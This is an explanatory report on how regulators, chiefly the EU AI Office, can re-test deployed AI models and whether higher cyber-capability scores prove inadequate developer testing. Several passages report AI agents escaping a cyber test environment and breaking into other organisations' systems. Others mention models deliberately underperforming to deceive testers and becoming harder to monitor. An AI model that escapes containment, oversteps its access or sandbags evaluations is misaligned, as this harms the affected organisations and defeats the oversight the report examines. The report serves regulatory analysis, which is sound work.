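# Regulator Re-testing of Deployed AI Models as Evidence of Inadequate Developer Testing

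## What a re-test is and why its score can differ

A re-test is an evaluation that a public authority, or a body working for one, carries out on an AI model whose developer has already tested and released it. The developer usually runs its own test in the weeks before release and uses the results to support its claim that the model is safe enough to put on the market. If the re-test produces a much higher score for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, it raises the suspicion that the developer did not test properly. Some laws require developers to test, as the European Union's AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose models. Under such a law, the suspicion becomes an allegation of breach, which can lead to fines. But the two scores rarely come from the same kind of test, which is much of the reason the gap between them is hard to interpret.

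### How a capability test works

A dangerous capability test measures whether a model can do things that would cause serious harm if misused, such as helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. In a typical cyber test, the tester builds an isolated computer network with a known flaw, hides a short string of text behind the flaw and instructs the model to find it. A language model can only produce text on its own, so the tester connects it to a scaffold (also called a harness), software that runs the model's commands, returns the output to it, keeps notes and starts the next step. This repeats until the model submits the string, gives up or reaches a limit. The score is the share of tasks on which the model submitted the right string.

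That limit is usually a token budget, which caps how many tokens (fragments of words) the model may process in one attempt. Testers set caps to keep costs down and to make models comparable. A single attempt is not very expensive even with a generous cap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs around $10 on average and below $60 at most. The total cost grows because a reliable result takes many tasks and several repeats of each.

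Scaffolds and budgets are part of elicitation, the technical work that brings out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: prompting the model to plan or split a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line or internet access, generating several answers and picking the best, building a scaffold, and having groups of model copies criticise one another's work. Some testers also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the kind of task in question. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A tester who does too little elicitation will report less capability than the model has, which is called under-elicitation.

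A score therefore belongs to a model together with the settings of its test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models at low to high token budgets and estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon on cyber tasks was around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours at 50 million. AISI concludes that capability is a curve over the computation used, and that if the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. The earlier AISI study found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cyber tasks, and going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is a little over four doublings.

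A larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model AISI tried levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work by running code or trying out an attack. Even in cyber testing, the effect varies by model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares two models on Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks. Model E reached the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed, but a much larger budget brought it almost no improvement. Model F mostly gave up long before the limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a small experiment on program repair, found the opposite for the weaker of its two models, which solved 11.1% of its tasks with no cap and none under any cap. All 108 of its capped runs exhausted their budget. Running out of tokens is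 therefore a reason to look further, but it does not by itself show that the model would have succeeded with more.

### A hypothetical example

The case below is hypothetical and its scores are invented, though AISI has used both of the token budgets in it.

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it on 50 cyber tasks, with one attempt at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The model solves 10 of them, or 20%. The developer's policy sets a capability threshold of 40%, at which it must add further protection. The model is well below that threshold, and the developer releases it. Eight months later, a government evaluator gives the model the same 50 tasks under different conditions, and it solves 27.

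| | Developer's test | Government re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Before release | Eight months later |
| Version of the model | With safeguards | Unguarded |
| Scaffold | The developer's, at the time | A newer one |
| Token budget per attempt | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 |
| Tasks solved, of 50 | 10 (20%) | 27 (54%) |
| Against the 40% threshold | Below | Above |

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. An unguarded version, which developers keep for testing and often call "helpful-only", has few or none of them. The evaluator counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, so it may use up to 250 million tokens on a task where the developer used at most 2.5 million, a hundredfold difference.

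AISI, a government tester, describes a similar case in which a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million and cross a threshold that matters for risk. The figures are illustrative, but AISI regards the situation as realistic.

### Explanations for the gap

Five things could account for the 17 extra tasks, alone or together, and the developer would not be to blame for all of them.

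The model may have changed between the two tests. Developers update models after release, sometimes without changing the name, and could have made several updates in eight months. If the evaluator tested a later, more capable version, the developer's 20% may have been correct for the version it released. The developer might still have had a duty to test the update, but failing to do that is different from testing poorly before release.

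Every score depends partly on chance because a model's output varies from run to run. A model that solves 10 tasks on Monday may solve 8 or 13 on Tuesday under identical settings. AISI says the samples in its own cyber experiments were large enough to show the effect of bigger budgets but too small to measure the true success rates precisely. Nobody is at fault for bad luck, but a developer that bases a release decision on 50 single attempts has chosen a test whose result luck can change.

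The regulator and the developer may have different access and tools. For its long runs, AISI used a compaction tool, which lets a model keep track of more of its earlier work within a fixed amount of working memory. Without a similar tool, a large budget may help little. A developer could not have used a scaffold that did not yet exist, but it is fair to ask why it ignored one that was freely available. Tools can also break. In AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a team reviewed 6,390 transcripts of test runs and found faults in tool use among the quality problems. If a developer never reads its transcripts, it may mistake a failure caused by a broken tool for a lack of capability in the model.

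The same transcripts contained refusals. A model that refuses to attack the practice network fails the task even if it could have succeeded, and in the example the evaluator's unguarded version would seldom refuse. The developer is in a weaker position here because it had the unguarded version all along and could have tested it. It can defend its test if the test was meant to show what the public could get out of the released product, but not if the developer presented the 20% as the limit of what the model can do.

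The remaining reason a re-test can score higher is that it allows the model more tokens and more attempts. More attempts alone can raise a score a lot, because a model that solves a given task one time in five will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time. Whether the developer should have allowed more depends partly on when it ran its test. According to AISI, larger budgets rarely changed results until recently, because models lost track of the task and stalled. Since November 2025, AISI has found that new models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. A cap of 2.5 million tokens was ordinary practice in early 2025, but it would be harder to justify for a new model in late 2026, after AISI had published its results.

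These causes are hard to separate afterwards. The evaluator in the example changed the version, the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts at once, so the two totals don't show how many of the 17 tasks each change accounts for. Even AISI, which compared models under the same type of scaffold, says it cannot state precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. The distinction matters in law because the European Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose model for an intentional or negligent breach, as a legal commentary on Mondaq explains. Neither word describes a developer whose score was low because of chance or because a better tool did not yet exist.

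### Four views of what the higher score proves

On the strictest view, the 54% itself shows a breach, because the developer had a duty to find out what its model could do and an outside tester did so instead. Others hold that the higher score shows only more effort, since a tester who spends a hundred times as much should expect to find more. Some would accept proof of breach only from a test whose tasks, settings and pass mark the authority had fixed in advance, so that the developer knew what it had to meet. Others think re-tests should lead to correction rather than punishment, with the developer revising its risk assessment and strengthening its safeguards whoever was to blame for the low score.

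### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a regulator finding a developer in breach based on a re-test, and case law has yet to settle the dispute.

The European Union has come closest to having the means to re-test models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office began by sending developers formal requests for information (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, on 29 August according to Mondaq), with questions about security, independent external evaluations and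 the monitoring of models on the market. Mondaq describes an evaluation by the office itself as a later step, for cases where the information is insufficient. Mätzler notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, so it is at least preparing for that step.

The autumn's enforcement news was instead about incidents during tests. In July, agents built on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, then reported three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. By mid-October the EU was looking into both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. At that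 stage the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The Commission sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that information requests always come first but that investigations are possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg News, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the Commission plans to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month (via Reuters in Newpost's *Bloomberg*, 2026). Such proceedings would examine how the companies contained their agents and what they reported, not whether a developer's capability score had been too low.

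Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and two other civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urge EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

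## Who can require a developer to open its model for testing

An evaluator can do some re-testing of a released model without asking the developer. It can buy access as other customers do, or download the model if the developer has published its weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). But a customer normally gets the current version with its safeguards on. The evaluator in the hypothetical example used a version without safeguards, which developers do not usually offer to customers. To compare its 54% with the developer's 20%, it would also need the records of the developer's earlier test. An authority can obtain the unguarded version and the records only with the developer's consent or through a legal power to demand them.

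The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to open its model for testing, under Article 91 on information, Article 92 on evaluations and Article 101 on fines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not postpone the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's online edition of the amended Act marks no changes to the three articles.

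### Requests for information

The procedure normally starts with a request for documents. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, and for any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to cover the token budget, scaffold and transcripts of a developer's own capability test.

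Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office, can also ask the Commission, with reasons, to send a request.

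It is less clear how soon a provider that doesn't respond would be fined. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, but risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Commission. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models, and providers must supply what the Commission requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a provider doesn't respond, the Commission sends a new request and can impose a fine after that, though the Act's wording would allow a fine sooner.

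### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two purposes, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may assess whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, meaning risks of serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models.

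A re-test meant to find out whether a developer tested properly is most naturally a compliance evaluation, so the office would first have to request information and find it insufficient. A developer that had handed over every log could argue that the information was sufficient and that the office had no reason to test. The office could reply that even complete records may not show whether the testing was adequate. If the logs show that the developer stopped at 2.5 million tokens, for example, the office would need another run to find out what the model would have done with more. The office's argument looks stronger, because the information is meant to let it assess compliance, though Article 92 does not define "insufficient".

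An evaluation of systemic risk does not require an earlier request for information. The article gives an alert from the scientific panel as a reason to start one, but the words "in particular" leave room for other reasons, such as a high score published by an outside tester. This ground covers only models with systemic risk, which excludes little in practice because the Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to the providers of those same models.

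Article 92 does not settle whether the Commission could use a score from a systemic-risk evaluation to prove that the developer's earlier test was inadequate. A developer would probably object that the AI Office had chosen the systemic-risk ground to avoid the condition attached to the other ground. Every request for access must state its purpose and reasons, so the AI Office could reduce the risk of that objection by naming both purposes from the start, provided it had already sent a request for information.

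Before it requests access, the office may hold another structured dialogue, this time about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This optional step would help an evaluator who wants a fair comparison, because an evaluator who already knows the developer's settings can include runs that repeat them. Learning the settings afterwards may mean starting the tests again.

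A developer might argue that an unguarded version of its model falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model because it never sold that version to anyone. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* prints alongside the article, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The reply would be that the unguarded version is a means of examining the released model, which clearly falls within the definition, and that the Commission's detailed rules on access extend well beyond what customers can use.

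### What an access decision can demand

The European Commission adopted those rules on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Article 2 requires a decision requesting access to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. The regulation lists several levels of access that the decision may include. The uses in the right-hand column below are illustrations and do not come from the regulation.

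| Level of access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API), the connection through which other software uses the model | Run test tasks on the released version |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the developer reserves for its staff |
| Source code | Examine the software that runs the model |
| Model weights | Run the model on other computers or fine-tune it |
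| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running and with what settings |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state during use | Follow the model's internal processing during a task and intervene in it |

The list is open-ended, and access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission therefore has a good argument that it can demand access to an unguarded version if the developer's own staff can use one.

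The decision may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matter for long tests. The re-test in the example has 50 tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so it could use up to 12.5 billion tokens. If the developer limited the evaluator to 100,000 tokens a minute, the full test could take almost three months. A developer could therefore grant access and still prevent the kind of test most likely to produce a higher score.

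Article 2 requires providers to ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A tight rate limit would be an obvious example, and a contract clause that prohibits attempts to break into a practice network might be another. Safeguards are harder to classify. A filter that blocks every cyber task impedes an evaluation of what the model can do, but an evaluator who wants to know what the public can get out of the product needs to test it with the filter on. The constraints that the developer has to remove will largely depend on the purpose that the Commission states in its request.

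The Commission's access must also be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A developer could reasonably resist handing over a copy of its weights if the evaluator can run every planned test through an internal connection. Each additional copy increases the risk of theft, and the Commission questioned developers about model theft, among other subjects, in August. The Commission has a stronger case for obtaining the weights if the evaluator needs to fine-tune the model and the developer offers no way to do so on its own computers. The Commission may also have the developer stop logging the tests, which protects their confidentiality but makes the result harder for the developer to check.

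### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it, and it may need to. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies, a modest number for a body that supervises developers from the United States to China. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

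Under Articles 3 and 4 of the implementing regulation, the Commission usually chooses experts through a public call for expressions of interest. It can use the call to build a standing list and later select experts from it without a new procedure. It can also appoint scientific panel members as experts directly, or hire experts under the EU's general procurement rules.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with other providers are relevant because an evaluator who works for a competitor could have an interest in a damaging result. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not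 automatically exclude an expert. A strict ban could leave the Commission short of qualified people, since much of the experience in testing advanced models comes from work with their developers.

Experts must declare their interests, keep business secrets and maintain adequate security throughout the appointment. A developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment because of them only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objections. A developer with a plausible but unproven complaint about an expert's independence may therefore have to let the test go ahead and dispute the result later.

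### Fines for refusing access

The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access to its model. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

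The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaching the Act's other duties for general-purpose models, including by failing to test properly. A developer that expects a bad result therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing access. It might still be tempted to refuse, because the Commission would then have to prove inadequate testing without a test of its own. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators commonly use to increase pressure for as long as a company refuses, but it sets no rate for them.

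Under Article 5 of the implementing regulation, the Commission may request information from a developer and evaluate its models before opening proceedings for a fine. It can also order urgent interim measures at that stage.

### How long after release the Commission can act

Developers can be fined over a test years after they ran it. Article 10 of the implementing regulation gives the Commission five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. The five years restart whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information or access to a model, inviting a developer to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a case about the Commission's decision is pending before the EU's Court of Justice.

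Suppose a developer ran an inadequate test on 1 October 2026. If the Commission did nothing, in October 2031 it would lose the power to fine the developer for that test. A request for information in October 2029 would extend the period to October 2034. A request for access to the model in 2033 would restart the period, but the ten-year maximum would end it in October 2036.

The starting date of the five-year time limit is open to dispute. For continuing conduct, the period begins only when the conduct ends. If an inadequate test is a single act, the period begins on the day of the test. If the failure lasts for as long as the developer keeps the model on the market without an adequate assessment, the period may not begin until the developer corrects the assessment or withdraws the model. The second reading would favor the Commission, which could argue that the risk to the public continues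 after release. A developer could answer that this reading would make the time limit almost meaningless for any model that stays on sale.

The limit applies only to fines. Articles 91 and 92 set no deadline for requesting information or testing a model, so the Commission could evaluate an old model for its current risks even after it could no longer impose a fine. It may have trouble finding the right version, because the implementing regulation does not require developers to keep old ones.

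### The first requests and what followed

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Reports differ on whether it made the first requests on 24 or 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv published an interview on 26 August in which Commission vice-president Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked them about security and external evaluation, including how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

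These questions are related to re-testing but do not address it directly. The published accounts mention no request for a developer's capability scores or for access to a model. These accounts may be incomplete, since Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce those risks.

According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, every company had replied by 9 November and the AI Office was analysing the answers. In its further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been over the summer, which of them affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according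 to Uuk. Both companies had briefed the Commission on the incidents before they became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese media that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Her remark supports the case for evaluations under Article 92, because a developer can answer every question honestly and still leave out a danger it has not noticed, as happens with under-elicitation.

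As of early December 2026, there is no public report that the AI Office has begun an evaluation under Article 92. Euronews wrote in October that the EU was "investigating" the two companies, but the publicly known steps were informal talks and requests for information. Article 92 does not require the office to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way. The civil society groups behind the November open letter seem not to have known of one, since they urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission's information requests were followed by evaluations.

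### Models released before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but *Article 111* of the EU AI Act gives providers of models that were on the market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025), the rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for existing ones in August 2027.

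If the Commission wanted to test an older model for systemic risk before August 2027, the developer would have good grounds to refuse, because the transition rule postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", including the duty to provide access. After that date the Commission could demand access, but a higher score would not show that the developer broke the Act when it first released the model, because the duty to test did not exist at the time. The Commission would have to show that the developer's assessment was still inadequate after the transition period ended.

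According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a model and a modified version of it both benefit from the transition if both reached the market before 2 August 2025, and neither does if both came later. If the model came before that date but its update came after, the outcome depends on whether the update counts as a new model. This question will arise in fewer re-tests as developers replace their older models.

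### The United States

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to let the government test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, relies on voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They provide for access to major new models before and after release, so they cover re-tests. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline, and CAISI cannot fine it. CAISI does not need an agreement to test models whose weights anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that it evaluated in 2025.

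The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating AI developers, can demand documents, written answers, testimony and physical objects in consumer protection cases. It could use this power to obtain the logs of a capability test, and might argue that the power also covers the files containing a model's weights. It has no procedure comparable to Article 92 of the EU AI Act for running its own tests on a developer's systems, and it does not enforce a general duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Because the FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, a re-test would mainly help it show that a developer had misled people about a model's safety.

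California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information, but neither law gives the state power to require access to a model for testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, imposes similar disclosure duties. Virkkunen told ECO that several US states were also carrying out investigations, but a state can investigate an incident by demanding records and questioning witnesses, without running the model.

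A US federal bill that has not become law would go further than the EU's rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a system unless they complied. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day.

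### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea has compulsory powers, though they mainly concern records. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computation to identify, assess and reduce risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT can order a company it suspects of a breach to submit materials, and can send officials to its premises to inspect books, documents and other items, which could include records of capability tests. It is unclear whether officials could also run a new test on the model, because the Act contains nothing like the EU's list of access levels. The penalties are also far smaller, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

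The United Kingdom's AISI has published some of the most detailed research on elicitation, but no statute lets it demand a model or documents. It needs developers' consent to test unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Its findings could still have legal consequences in the EU, because a high score published by AISI might prompt the AI Office to open a systemic-risk evaluation. To test more than the public product, the office would need its own access decision, because a developer's agreement with AISI does not give the Commission the right to use the same version.

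## The view that a higher score shows a breach

The strictest view is that the 54% in the hypothetical example itself proves a breach. The argument for this view comes from the wording of the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice rather than from a particular scholar or official. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article, supports the argument's starting point by reading the Code as requiring evaluations that elicit what a model can do in practice.

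### The duty to evaluate in Article 55

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, to identify and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to fall under these rules if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

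The article sets no token budget, number of attempts or score, and it does not require the developer to discover everything the model can do. Lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to use proper means. A surgeon must operate competently but does not guarantee a cure, so a patient's death does not by itself prove malpractice. If Article 55 required a result, the 54% would come close to proving a breach. But it describes how to evaluate, so it looks more like a duty of means. The strict view therefore has to link the evaluator's score to a fault in the developer's methods, and the Code of Practice offers a way to do so because it describes the methods in some detail.

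### What the Code of Practice asks for

Independent experts prepared the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55. That month CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

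Appendix 3 of that chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The developer must use techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by performing badly on purpose. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what relevant "misuse actors" could do, such as a criminal group that wants to use the model for cyberattacks. It must also match the model's expected use, including the kinds of scaffolds and tools customers are likely to connect to it.

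The Code's glossary defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. A developer therefore cannot defend a cap of 2.5 million tokens merely by showing that its competitors use the same one. The glossary also links elicitation to measuring the "full range" of capabilities that "can likely be attained". Supporters of the strict view would stress "full range", and a developer would reply that the phrase covers only capabilities that can "likely" be attained.

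Appendix 3 also covers the resources test teams need. They need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse an evaluation, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. They also need enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineers who can check the results for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score.

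The developer's test in the example compares badly with several of these requirements.

| Appendix 3 of the Code | The developer's test |
|---|---|
| Elicitation that at least matches relevant misusers | One attempt per task, with at most 2.5 million tokens |
| Scaffold and tools equivalent to those in expected use | The developer's own scaffold, which may be adequate if customers had nothing better |
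| Access for the test team to the version with the fewest safeguards | The team tested the version with safeguards |
| Enough computation for long runs and repeats | A low cap and no repeats |

The AI Office could find all of this in the developer's records without running the model. For each model, signatories must give the office a report describing how they elicited its capabilities. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards to the risk with the model "fully elicited", a comparison the developer cannot make if it has tested only the version with safeguards. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least 10 years after the model's release.

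Other developers' practices are also evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation that eight developers reported with the requirements in Appendix 3. OpenAI reported results from up to 12 attempts per task in cyber tests of GPT-5, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer that made a single attempt at each task would be behind both its competitors and the state of the art. The institute found no mention of elicitation for models from Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, though those companies may have done some without publishing it.

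A developer's choice of tasks can also be inadequate, whatever the model scored on them. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 questions from existing benchmarks and concluded that public benchmarks alone cannot provide enough evidence for the risk assessment the Code requires. It found no questions on the capabilities most relevant to a loss of human control over AI.

Even if the records already show poor methods, a re-test can help rebut a defence that they leave open. The developer could admit that its budget was small but argue that a larger one would have made no difference, as was true for some models and tasks in the studies by AISI and others. That argument would be hard to sustain if the re-test produced a much higher score with a larger budget.

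### From the higher score to the breach

The strict view's argument has four steps:

1. The developer had to bring out at least as much of the model's capability as a relevant misuser could.
2. The evaluator used only means that such a misuser had.
3. The evaluator brought out more than the developer did.
4. The developer therefore failed to do what the law required.

The argument depends on who counts as a relevant misuser, which under the Code follows from risk scenarios that the developer writes. A developer that considered only amateurs with little money could say that five attempts at 50 million tokens each went beyond its scenario. The Code requires the scenarios to be appropriate, so the AI Office could reply that the developer should have considered organised criminals too, but it would have to establish this before the score could count against the developer. The Code's rules on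 protecting models from theft describe outside attackers with a budget of up to €1 million. The Code does not apply that figure to elicitation, but compared with such a budget, the re-test's 250 long runs look affordable, at about $2,500 by AISI's average cost.

The evaluator in the example also had means that a misuser may have lacked. It used an unguarded version of the model, which a criminal could match only by getting past the safeguards, and a newer scaffold, which may not have existed when the developer ran its test. To judge the developer fairly, the evaluator would have to repeat the test with techniques available at the time. If the model then solved 18 tasks instead of 27, only 8 of the 17 extra tasks would count against the developer. The score would be 36%, below the 40% threshold, but the accusation could still succeed because Appendix 3 requires the developer to elicit capabilities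 properly, whether or not the result would have changed the decision to release the model.

The score comparison also has to be sound, meaning the evaluator tested the same model, scored it the same way and found a difference too large to be due to chance.

Even then, the conclusion assumes that any developer who matched the misuser would have found roughly what the evaluator found. Two competent teams with equal budgets will write different prompts and build different scaffolds, and one will do better. How much this weakens the argument depends on how the evaluator got the higher score. If the evaluator only raised the token cap and allowed more attempts, any competent team could have done the same, and the score is strong evidence that the developer did too little. The score is much weaker evidence if it depended on a technique that few teams would have thought of.

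### Why the Code expects some under-elicitation

The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, not to eliminate it. When a developer decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. This margin would be pointless if every test revealed a model's full capabilities. A developer can fairly argue that the Code expects some good tests to produce scores that are too low, so a low score cannot in itself be a breach.

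Supporters of the strict view can cite the safety margin as evidence against the developer. In the example, the developer's score was 20 percentage points below its threshold, and the re-test exceeded that score by 34 points. They would say that either the test or the margin was inadequate. But this reasoning relies on hindsight. If earlier tests of similar models had come out at most 10 points too low, a 20-point margin would have looked cautious when the developer chose it. The accusation would be more convincing against a developer that had seen larger errors before or had never checked how large its errors were.

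The Code also requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk. It lets developers use less advanced methods if they "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. This could protect a developer that ran a basic test on a weak model, but it would be little help to the developer in the example, whose model solved a fifth of the cyber tasks under a tight cap.

### Duties that continue after release

The strict view is easier to defend if the accusation is about what the developer did after release. Under the Code, a developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include the model gaining access to new tools or more computation, and major improvements in evaluation methods. The developer must then redo the full risk assessment, though it can keep any parts that are still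 appropriate.

A developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and available tools have not changed. Eight months passed between the two tests in the example. If a better scaffold appeared in the third month and AISI published its findings on larger budgets in the fourth, the developer had good reason to test again. It could no longer object that the evaluator's tools were not yet available, because they existed when the new assessment was due.

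The accusation would then be that the developer failed to reassess the model, which would not show that the test before release was poor. The Code also gives developers a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update, without saying how long that is, so a re-test a week after the new scaffold appeared would be weak evidence of such a failure.

### The legal status of the Code

A breach of the Code is not automatically a breach of the AI Act. The European Commission states in its answers to questions about the Code that the Code "does not impose obligations" and helps providers meet their existing obligations under the Act. A developer may show that it complied with the Act in some other adequate way. Anyone who holds the strict view therefore has to treat Appendix 3 as evidence of what "state of the art" means in Article 55, and a court might not accept every detail of the appendix.

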